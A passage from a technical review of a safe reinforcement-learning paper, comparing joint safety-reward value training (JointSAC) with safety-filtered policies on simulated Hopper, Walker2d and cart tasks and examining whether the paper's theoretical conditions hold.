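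The networks also depart from the theory. The safety critic's learning rate was twice the joint critic's, but the proof needs that ratio to grow without bound. On Hopper, $K$ was 800. For that value to satisfy the formula, a robot with an average reward of 3.27 per step would need a safety value of at least 0.41 in every safe state, which is impossible near the edge of the safe region. The good results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them because its conditions were not met.

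Rao and colleagues also trained policies on four tasks with scales $K$ from 200 to 2,000. Reward generally rose with $K$, as the theory predicts, and safety changed little, but training on Walker2d became unstable at high $K$. They acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee. They also acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined, continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state, which are hard to obtain outside a simulator.

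### Joint training against separate training

JointSAC earned almost three times as much reward as the safety filter on Hopper. This need not conflict with the theorem of Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter does not reduce reward, because the theorem applies only when the task policy trains with the filter in place and the filter allows every admissible action.

The Hopper result suggests that the filtered robot hardly moved. In Gymnasium, the Hopper's reward at each step is 1 for staying upright plus its forward speed, for up to 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still would score about 1,000. The filtered Hopper's 1,170 corresponds to an average speed of 0.17 metres per second, compared with 2.27 for JointSAC. Walker2d has the same bonus for staying upright, and the filtered robot's 973 there is slightly less than it would score by standing still.

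JointSAC scored much higher with almost no increase in falls, which indicates that the filtered robot was missing a great deal of safe reward. The filter may have blocked too many safe actions. The task policy is another likely cause, since Rao and colleagues describe it as "safety-oblivious", which implies that it was trained without a filter. Such a policy may keep proposing moves that the filter overrides, as in the touchdown game. The Hopper scores are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

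A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix does separate them. It uses a cart like the braking cart, without disturbances, on a grid of about 60,000 states. The cart must keep its position between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at 1.2. Rao and colleagues computed everything exactly and checked that their filters allowed every admissible action and no others. All the methods kept the cart within the limits, and the table shows how far each one's return fell short of the best safe policy's.

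| Method | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value, $K = 20{,}000$ | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, $K = 10{,}000$ | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, $K = 5{,}000$ | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| Joint value, $K = 1{,}000$ | 5.61 | 11.20 |
| Task critic picks among admissible actions | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Filter picks the nearest admissible action | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Filter switches to the fallback | 0.45 | 0.82 |

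The filters in the last three rows are exact, so their shortfall comes entirely from the task critic. Because the critic was trained without the safety limit, it ranks actions as if the cart could continue to 1.2. The joint value avoids this mistake because it includes the limit from the start. At the highest scale, the joint value has no shortfall, but at half that scale it does worse on average than all three filters.

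The experiment does not include a task policy trained with the exact filter. By the theorem of Oh and colleagues, such a policy would have zero shortfall, so with exact values, filtered training and joint training at a sufficient scale earn the same reward. A fair neural comparison would compare JointSAC with a task policy trained with the same learned filter, and would show whether errors in the filter or errors from the large scale $K$ do more harm.
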